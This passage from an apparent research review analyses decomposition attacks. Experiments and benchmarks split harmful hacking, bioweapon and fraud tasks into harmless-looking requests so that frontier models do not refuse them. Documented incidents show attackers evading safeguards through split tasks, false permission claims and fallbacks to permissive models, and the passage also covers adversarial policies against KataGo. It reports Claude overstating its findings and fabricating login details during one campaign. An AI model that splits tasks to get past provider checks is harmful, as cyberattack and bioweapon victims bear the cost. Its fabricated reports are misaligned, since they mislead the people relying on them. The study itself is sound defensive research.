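The refusals came from a prompt that Russinovich and colleagues added, which told the model to help with ordinary programming and defensive security but to decline offensive work. The hacking experiment therefore simulates a provider stricter than the real ones. They consider the test conservative because the same prompt accompanied every consultation, and the consultant was free to refuse. This defence is fair for the individual answers, which the consultant gave under a stricter policy than usual.

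It is less clear that a prompt is a good stand-in for a provider's full defences, since nearly all the closed-model refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded came from outside the model. The prompt also told the consultant to judge its help cumulatively over the conversation, but this could do little when every consultation was a new conversation. A provider that links requests by account would have more information to judge from.

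The biology experiment does not depend on the added prompt in the same way. GPT-5.5's answers scored zero when it received the biology requests directly, with only its provider's safeguards in place.

### Success on the hacking tasks

The table gives the number of candidates solved with a consultant, out of the number of candidates.

| Orchestrator | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
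|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8/14 | 7/9 | 3/9 | 2/3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6/21 | 6/15 | 0/22 | 0/13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6/16 | 4/11 | 0/9 | 1/4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2/21 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/8 |

Some of these counts are too small to support a percentage. Two successes in three tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The percentages also describe only the gap between two models. Across all of BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of 43 tasks with its tools alone, and GPT-5.5's help added three, which would raise its total from 33% to 40%.

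Opus's higher percentages don't show that it is the better consultant, because it solved fewer tasks in the raw condition, so its candidate sets are smaller and contain different tasks. On tasks in both consultants' sets, the choice of consultant made little difference for several orchestrators. On CyBench, Muse solved the same six tasks with either one. Qwen solved four with both and one more only with GPT-5.5, while Gemma-4-12B solved two with both and two more only with Opus.

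BountyBench was harder for every orchestrator that consulted GPT-5.5 except the small Gemma, which scored low on both benchmarks. Russinovich and colleagues attribute the difference to the work left after the consultant gives a good answer. The orchestrator still has to keep track of a long task and assemble an end-to-end attack, and none of this is visible to the consultant.

### Limits set by the orchestrator

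The table's rows are hard to compare because a weaker orchestrator fails more tasks on its own and so has more candidates, some of them easier. The task-by-task results that Russinovich and colleagues published allow a fairer comparison. All 14 CyBench candidates for Gemma-4-31B with GPT-5.5 were also candidates for Gemma-4-12B. Gemma-4-31B solved eight of them, and Gemma-4-12B solved none. With Opus, Gemma-4-31B solved seven of its nine candidates, and Gemma-4-12B again solved none. The few CyBench tasks that Gemma-4-12B did solve with help were ones Gemma-4-31B could solve alone.

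This difference is unlikely to be luck. If the two models had been equally good at using GPT-5.5, there would have been only a 1 in 128 chance that one of them would have done better on all eight tasks where they differed.

Uplift depends on more than the weak model's size. Muse is almost as large as the bigger Gemma, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as designed especially for agent work on a user's own machine. GPT-5.5 solved 23 BountyBench tasks, and 22 of them were candidates for Muse, so Muse had solved at most one of them alone. No orchestrator had more room for uplift, yet Muse gained nothing. A very wide gap between the two models can mean that the weak one lacks the skills to use the help it receives.

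Russinovich and colleagues also compare Gemma-4-31B with Qwen. Each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but with help from GPT-5.5, Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more. They conclude that two orchestrators with equal scores can differ in how well they use help. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two models had only eight candidate tasks in common and differed on three. If the models were equally good at using help, all three differences would favor the same model a quarter of the time.

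Research on harmless tasks suggests one reason weaker orchestrators gain less. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trained advisers for other models and found that a four-billion-parameter model benefited more from exact instructions than from advice to reason carefully. A large frontier model gained mostly from general advice. One explanation the paper offers is that a small model has little capacity to spare for deciding when general advice applies.

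If that is right, hiding the overall task from the consultant lowers a weak orchestrator's performance more than a strong one's. A consultant that sees only a fragment of the task can give exact instructions for that fragment, but it can't identify which problem to tackle next or detect that the whole approach is wrong.

### The number of consultations

A matched case in the study by Russinovich and colleagues suggests that making more calls to the strong model does not necessarily mean more harm. One BountyBench task was a candidate for both Gemma-4-31B and Muse, with both consultants. Gemma solved it with each consultant, using three consultations each time. It inspected the available material itself, asked about one obstacle, tested the answer and moved on to the next.

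Muse failed all six of its attempts. In the three attempts with Opus, it consulted Opus 18, 21 and 27 times. Opus refused 19 of these 66 requests. Another problem was that Muse repeatedly asked Opus to read files that only Muse could open, and kept asking about points that earlier answers had settled.

An attempt stops when it succeeds, so an orchestrator that is stuck will make more calls. The case therefore does not show that extra consultations do damage. Failed attempts were also longer in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which agents attempted two sets of hacking tasks without any consultant. Failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. Giving one of the agents twice as much text to work with barely changed its success rate on the harder set, although that agent often reached the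 limit.

Researchers have to control the number of calls to measure what the calls themselves contribute. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) did this with harmless tasks in *Ask Your Advisor*. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro gave advice at chosen moments. On 50 software repairs, Flash alone succeeded 18% of the time and Pro alone 62%. The table shows the results for different ways of deciding when to consult.

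| When Flash received advice | Consultations per task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random moments | 2.53 | 28.0 |
| By a fixed rule (start, end, when stuck) | 2.75 | 41.3 |
| When a trained controller chose | 2.78 | 48.0 |

Success varied by 20 points depending on when the weak agent consulted the strong model, even though the number of consultations was almost the same. The controller was a small separate program, and neither language model received any training.

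More consultations also helped on some tasks. When the system consulted Pro at every opportunity, raising the limit from four consultations to ten increased success on the software repairs from 34.0% to about 55%. The same change added only four percentage points on command-line tasks and lowered success on customer-service tasks. The value of another consultation therefore depends on the task and on how the weaker model uses the answer.

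The weaker model, Flash, often ignored the advice. Under the trained controller, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures on software repairs. A language model assigned the causes, and human checks confirmed that in these cases Flash had received relevant advice but not acted on it. When the system's own language model decided when to ask, it made only about one request for every two tasks, mostly in the last third of the work.

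These models were cooperating openly, and the adviser knew the task and the progress so far. An orchestrator that conceals its purpose has the same problems of deciding when to ask for advice and how to use it, and must also turn each difficulty into a question that makes sense on its own.

### Success that another try might have brought

The candidate rule selects tasks that the orchestrator failed three times. Some of those failures are bad luck, as with the questions that Brown and colleagues selected, so the orchestrator would solve some of these tasks on new attempts even without help.

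An orchestrator that solves a task 10% of the time fails three attempts in a row with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the task will usually qualify as a candidate. The orchestrator then gets three new attempts, this time with a consultant. Even if the consultant contributes nothing, at least one of these attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, so U would be about 27% if all candidates were like this one.

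Agents do vary this much between identical runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran a coding agent twice on 980 tasks, with the same model and no added help, and 113 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try and 52.9% within five. It would therefore have solved about 28% of the tasks it failed at first if given four more tries (18.5 / 65.6). Results on hacking tasks are no more consistent. In the joint exercise by the AI institutes, the two agents succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% and 57% of the tasks in the easier set.

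The obvious check is to run the tools-only condition for three more attempts on every candidate and subtract the share it solves from U. Russinovich and colleagues report no such rerun in the main study or its appendices. They do describe their candidate-only results as primarily descriptive, because selecting tasks on failure rules out the usual statistical comparison of the two conditions.

Their published counts nevertheless limit how much luck could explain. Let q be the chance that the orchestrator fails a given task three times in a row, which differs from task to task. The expected share of tasks that become candidates is the average of q. A rerun would fail on an expected share

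(average of q²) / (average of q)

of those candidates, and this is never smaller than the average of q. Put simply, tasks that the orchestrator has failed are harder than average, so a rerun should do no better on them than the first three attempts did on all the tasks.

GPT-5.5 solved 32 CyBench tasks, of which Gemma-4-31B alone solved 18 and failed 14. Gemma could therefore reach at most about 56% (18/32) by luck, which is almost the same as the 57% it achieved with GPT-5.5's help. The totals alone don't rule out that this help added nothing.

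That possibility is remote, however, because luck reaches the ceiling only if all 32 tasks are equally hard, and CyBench tasks range from very easy to hard. Other results in the study show that luck can fall far below the ceiling. For Qwen on BountyBench with GPT-5.5, the ceiling is 14/23 = 61%, but Qwen solved none of its nine candidates even with help. For Gemma-4-12B on CyBench with GPT-5.5, the ceiling is 11/32 = 34%, but the model solved 10%. Unless consulting GPT-5.5 made these orchestrators worse, their chances of success on a rerun were low.

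The larger Gemma's results were also consistent. Eight CyBench tasks were candidates for it with both consultants, and it solved five of them in both sets of attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the consultants added nothing, the expected number solved in both sets would be about 0.6 (8 × 0.27²).

So at least part of Gemma-4-31B's uplift on CyBench is very probably real, but 57% likely overstates it. If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, luck would account for nearly four of the eight successes. Muse solved six of 21 tasks with GPT-5.5, about as many as the same chance would produce without a consultant. The true chances could be lower or higher than 10%, and only a rerun would show how much of each result is due to luck.

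### Scores on biology

The biology results do not have this selection problem, because every request went through every condition. Russinovich and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B answer harmful requests about biological weapons, and a model scored the answers from 0 to 100 against guides written by an expert. Across all requests, Gemma averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the tools, and 83.1 with either GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok-4.3 as a consultant.

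Of the 20.8-point rise, 13.0 points came with the tools and 7.8 with the consultant. Besides note-keeping, the tools included instructions for breaking down the problem and information from the scoring guides, so part of the 13 points may reflect knowing what the judge would look for. Both the tools-only and the consultant conditions had that information, so it should not directly inflate the 7.8 points. Gains from consulting were generally larger where the knowledge has ordinary scientific uses.

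Grok-4.3 was both the judge and one of the two consultants. Jones and colleagues had excluded their judge, GPT-4, from the models they tested because language models tend to favour their own writing. The average with GPT-5.5 as consultant matched the average with Grok, which is some reassurance because Grok did not contribute to the GPT-5.5 answers. But the judge may still have preferred fuller or more polished text in general, which both consultants could have supplied.

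A higher score means that a written answer better met the guide's standards. Russinovich and colleagues did no laboratory work and warn against reading the scores as success or failure in practice. The 7.8 points are therefore harder to interpret than eight solved hacking tasks, even though the points are based on many more answers.

### Two missing comparisons

Russinovich and colleagues did not test an orchestrator that consults a copy of itself. Consulting the strong model adds its knowledge, but also a fresh look at a small problem and extra computation, since the consultant could write and test its own programs. A copy of the weak model would add the fresh look and the computation without the strong model's knowledge. Jones and colleagues ran a control of this kind for their fixed splits, as did Brown and colleagues.

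The study also doesn't compare the loop with a fixed split, so it measures what a consultant adds to an agent but doesn't test the 2024 prediction that an agent would achieve more than a fixed procedure. The earlier percentages can't supply this comparison because they come from different models and much shorter tasks. The matched case does show the mechanism at work. Testing one answer exposed a second problem, and Gemma then queried the consultant about it. A procedure that sent all its questions at the start would have had to include one about the second problem before any test had exposed it.

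As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it. Russinovich and colleagues offer the attack software only to qualified researchers, on request, so an exact replication needs their cooperation. Rerunning the tools-only condition would not require access to a strong model.

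## Split tasks carried out by agents, in tests and in real attacks

In the experiments so far, the strong model answered questions, and the weak model had to turn the answers into something that worked. Developers also sell strong models as agents that run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. When an agent carries out a subquery, it changes something outside the conversation, and the next subquery starts from the changed state. Copying customer records into a folder and making a folder public are both routine office tasks, but doing both to the same folder leaks the records. Nobody has to combine the results, because they are already together in the environment.

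The formal game needs one change to cover this. Its test r read a model's output, and now it has to read the state of the environment. Let s₀ be the state at the start, and let E give the state that results when model m carries out request xᵢ:

sᵢ = E(m, xᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

The adversary wins if r(sₖ) = 1 after k requests. This setup handles much of the assembly work that the weaker orchestrators failed at in the consultant experiments, but someone still has to plan how to split the task.

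### A benchmark designed for splitting

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents working in a simulated company's databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. Agents seldom refuse the tasks in older benchmarks. On OpenAgentSafety, for example, the three agents compared in the paper refused only 11–29% of the tasks.

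The researchers catalogued 335 neutral actions that the software allows, such as querying a database or posting a message. They wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each a graph of steps with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. A program filled in the steps with actions from the catalogue, a language model rejected implausible combinations, and GPT-4o described the goal of each remaining graph in ordinary language. The researchers checked every task themselves. Nearly half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime.

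Four criteria governed the construction:

1. The whole task is harmful.
2. It requires a sequence of dependent steps, so no single action completes it.
3. Each subtask is harmless in isolation, but completing all of them achieves the harmful goal.
4. A weak model without refusals fails when it attempts the whole task directly.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues ran them one at a time through three safety classifiers, which passed 96.5–97.3% of them. Tasks had six subtasks on average, so if the flagged subtasks are scattered at random, a classifier that passes 97% of subtasks would still flag at least one subtask in about one task in six (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17).

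GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks. Seven agents then received either the whole task or the subtasks in order. The researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one, so an agent could learn about earlier subtasks only from what those had left in the environment. Each task had roughly four checks, for a total of about 1,030. Three-quarters were fixed rules, such as whether a certain database row existed, and GPT-4o judged the rest. A task counted as completed only if it passed every check, and as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

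The table gives the results as percentages of the 253 tasks. The first row covers GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3.

| Agent | Whole task, refused | Whole task, completed | Split task, refused | Split task, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents (range) | 88.3–96.4 | at most 2.8 | 5.5–16.6 | 42.7–68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 |
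| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The four largest models ran only once, but with 253 tasks the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain these differences.

Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake in carrying them out. Refusals accounted for 2.8–32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the less capable GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading through the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. They found no consistent relation between success and the number of subtasks. If every step were equally likely to fail, longer tasks would succeed less often, so a few difficult steps probably cause many of the failures.

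GPT-4o wrote all the subtasks in advance, so the completion rates may understate what an agent loop would achieve.

### GPT-4o as the planner

DecompBench measures how splitting harmful tasks affects a strong agent. It used GPT-4o to split them, so it doesn't test whether a weak model could. GPT-4o is also a closed model, so an attacker who copied this set-up would have to send the whole harmful task to a provider, which a decomposition attack is meant to avoid.

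When given whole tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7% and refused 23.8%, so it completed about 21% of those it attempted (15.7 / 76.2). If the tasks it refused were no harder than the others, it would have completed about 21% of all the tasks had it refused none. With GPT-4o's subtasks, it completed 32.0%. Roughly 11 of the 16 points it gained therefore seem to come from receiving the work in smaller, planned pieces, and about five from avoiding refusals.

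The comparison also used a very weak model, Llama, which completed none of the tasks. The six agents' uplift over Llama is 43 to 68 points, but it would be about 22 to 48 points over the 21% that Qwen might reach without refusals. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model too, and it completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks, so an attacker able to run it might not need a closed model.

Kothamasu and colleagues did not give GPT-4o's subtasks to the Llama model. That test would have shown how much of the work needs a strong agent once a good plan exists.

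### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

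The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude split each attack into technical tasks for other instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The framework tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. People designed this system, but the framework and Claude, a strong model, divided the attacks into tasks.

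The attackers also lied to Claude, claiming to work for security companies and to be testing defences, so the campaign can't show how far splitting tasks alone would have got them. In DecompBench, the same agents received the same tasks both whole and split, which makes the effect of splitting much easier to see.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic inferred the overall share from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but did not publish a calculation. Outside security researchers questioned the figure when it appeared. The report contains no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other investigators could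 use to look for the same group.

Claude did a large share of the work, but not all of it was useful. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic says the intense, sustained activity helped it detect the attack. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. A slower attacker who made fewer requests would have given Anthropic less to notice.

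### Logs from attackers' machines

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyses records that coding assistants had left on attackers' computers, including the attackers' prompts. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online and had mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

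*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Talos's finding that attackers got around safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files. Simpler methods were also common. In many cases, attackers merely claimed to own the systems they were attacking, and the model went ahead without proof.

The clearest example of a split task is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without supervision over several months. Its operators defined more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 playbooks, each covering one stage of an attack, and no agent had the whole objective. The operators therefore split the work once, when they designed the toolkit, and reused that split on many targets. Cisco Talos found a series of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that a model had objected.

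Another case shows that a model can refuse too late when a task is split into pieces. Someone with little knowledge of programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly once the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic functions.

Attackers' gains depended heavily on their own skill, much as the orchestrators' gains did in the consultant experiments. Novices ended up with crude tools they could not improve, while experts built elaborate systems.

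All of these records come from people who failed to protect them, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. The records also cover legitimate security researchers, and Talos could not always tell them apart from attackers.

### Later cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar frameworks. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

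In one espionage operation, Chinese-speaking attackers targeted about 50 organizations. A lead agent divided the reconnaissance and the work inside victims' networks among many subagents running in parallel. As in 2025, a model did much of the splitting, and Claude served as the orchestrator.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons, splitting the work by hand across many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The group also ran several instances of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic found the accounts through its own investigations and banned them, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

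Some harmful projects already consist of ordinary-looking requests, so users don't need to split them up to hide their purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft documents for purchases that evaded European export controls. Anthropic observes that each price inquiry, tender document and supplier search looked mundane.

In the hacking cases, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the harm done. Anthropic published server addresses and other technical indicators for several of these cases, so outsiders can check parts of its account. Outsiders cannot check its descriptions of who split the work, because those rest on private conversations.

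Anthropic and Talos disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Talos thinks attackers' existing skill strongly affects what they achieve. The two companies studied different groups of attackers, which may explain part of the disagreement, and knowing how to organize a team of agents is arguably a technical skill itself. If Anthropic is right, the risk from this kind of misuse depends mainly on whether a weak model can do the organizing.

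### Attacks that used two models

No documented case shows a weak model directing a strong one. People or strong models directed most of the attacks above. A few other attackers combined different models, and some of these cases come close.

In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found an exposed server belonging to attackers who were breaking into government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes DeepSeek-v4-pro doing the reasoning and Claude Code carrying out the operations. Claude Code is a program that runs commands for a model, and users can connect it to models from other companies. DeepSeek may therefore have been the only model involved, and the findings do not establish that a Claude model answered any of the requests.

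A campaign against FortiGate firewalls is a closer match. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes how the attackers' custom program fed data from victims' networks to both DeepSeek and Claude, which produced attack plans and assessments of weaknesses. According to Cybersecurity News, analysts at the Cyber and Ramen blog found that DeepSeek wrote the plans while the attackers used Claude's coding abilities to carry out the assessments. To match the 2024 prediction, DeepSeek would also have had to choose what to ask Claude and use each answer to decide what to ask next, which dividing an attack into planning and execution does not require.

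A third arrangement used a permissive model as a substitute. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The investigation that followed led to a platform that resold access to AI models to biologists. Its developers had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, each model received work it would not refuse, but the software only chose a model for each request and did not break up a forbidden task. Anthropic does not claim that the biologists intended harm. The platform's operator regained access within days of being banned.

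Other attackers stopped using the model that refused. One attacker whose logs Talos studied spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack an app, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an autonomous agent on DeepSeek in 2026. The attacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but used Claude Code for little more than connection tests, and there were only signs of Codex use. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

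The DeepSeek agent did not break into any of its targets, because they lacked the settings that the published exploits required. Working manually, the attacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Help from a strong model seems most valuable in a situation like this, although a stronger model might have met the same obstacle. Unit 42 learned of the operation because the agent accidentally put the attacker's entire working folder online.

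Attackers may have had little reason to build anything more complicated. Strong models often helped when attackers falsely claimed to have permission, and attackers could use permissive models when the strong ones did not help. If providers block these easier methods, a weak orchestrator that consults a strong model becomes more attractive.

Such attacks may also have happened unnoticed. A provider sees only what reaches its own service, as Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the 2025 campaign. If the orchestrator ran on the attacker's computer and disguised its questions well, the provider would see only questions that looked ordinary. Files recovered from an attacker's computer could reveal both sides of the exchange, but investigators have obtained these mainly through attackers' mistakes. In the closest case among the files that Cisco Talos studied, a Turkish-speaking operator of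 a cryptocurrency-mining network asked an AI whether it could direct other AIs on three separate servers. Talos found no evidence that the system ever ran.

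## Reinforcement learning against a stronger player or grader

The second prediction that Jones and colleagues made in 2024 was that attackers would train a weak model to exploit a strong one. None of the attackers described so far is known to have done this. Researchers have done something similar in games for years, using reinforcement learning to beat players far stronger than the learner. The learner can win without becoming good at the game, by finding situations that the stronger player handles badly and steering play towards them. A policy that wins this way is called an adversarial policy, and its opponent is called the victim.

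### Freezing the victim

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated robots, the "victims", in simple contests such as penalty kicks and sumo wrestling. The victims had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers froze each victim, so that it stopped learning, and then trained an adversary against it.

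Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Let s be the state of the game, a the adversary's action and v the victim's action. The rules T determine what happens next from all three. If the victim's policy π_v never changes, the adversary can treat the victim as part of its surroundings:

T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π_v(s)

Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem without access to the victim's weights. The adversary's reward was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. A fixed opponent also makes learning easier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of agents trained to exploit a program that plays Liar's Poker, notes that a compact network is enough when the opponent is fixed.

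In one of the robot games, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary had trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as the runner.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by fixing what it saw of the blocker's position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of these games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to win.

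The method did not work in every game. In sumo, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims. It did worse still when the robots were four-legged, perhaps because it had fewer joints to confuse the victim with.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It used a different method, tripping the runner up, and won at least as often as the first adversary had.

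### A poor Go player that beats KataGo

The simulated robots were not very skilled, so a better victim might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human from roughly 100 visits per move.

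The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary's own network started with random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about one forty-eighth as much computation per position. It learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An adversary that loses every game against a much stronger player has little to learn from, much like a group of attempts that all fail in GRPO. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary started against an early, weak one and moved on to a stronger one once it won more than half its games. In the last stage, it played the strongest network with increasing amounts of search.

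The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the trick failed once KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then slowly surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

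| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 82 |
| 10 million | 72 |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helped KataGo. It is an impractical defense, however, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

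The adversary plays Go badly. It ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a beginner on the research team beat it. It can beat KataGo only because it has learned to exploit KataGo's particular mistakes.

Training this adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or about 2,200 days on a single data-centre GPU. That is still a lot of computation. An early version of KataGo had beaten two other leading programs, at least one of them superhuman, after only 513 GPU-days, so someone with the computation used for the adversary could have trained a very strong ordinary player. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about 750 GPU-days (4.7% of KataGo's computation), won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an attacker can succeed without being skilled at Go than that it can succeed with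 little computation.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else was running online. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the same idea against several programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one.

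A match in July 2026 gives a sense of how much the ring attack helps. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but he had a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). The expert who used the ring attack was a weaker player than Shin and gave KataGo a nine-stone head start, though against an older version of the program.

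### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer argues in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo had probably met too few ring-shaped groups in self-play to learn how to judge them. From December 2022, the project started 0.08% of its practice games from such positions. The original adversary then did far worse, and at 32 visits it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After more training against repaired networks, however, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

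In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other repairs. One repair alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against every repaired player. The table combines their results with the earlier result for May 2023 and adds a figure for heavier search from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked.

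| Repaired player | Attack | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, small centre | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, long shape | 512 | 81 |
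| After nine rounds | Ring, long shape | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

No repair worked at every level of search, and nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring. In the exception, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The transformer's result is less striking than it looks, because the transformer was a weaker player and needed about 32,000 visits to reach the level of top humans.

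The repairs made attacks harder. One adversary trained against the nine-round player used less than 5% of that player's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but it almost always lost at 4,096 visits. Another adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but it used 26% of the player's computation.

Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to block them. A defender who wants to find every attack first must therefore also train the adversaries, which takes most of the computation. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large, and that once an adversary has found one that works, its training does little to push it toward another.

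Tests against old attacks can therefore mislead. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the success of the known ring attack from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games. They did not train a new adversary, so their result is not comparable with those in the table.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training a policy against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a different two-player game by freezing each policy and training an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Population methods made policies harder to exploit. Training two players independently was much less effective, and exploiters beat the resulting policy more than 90% of the time.

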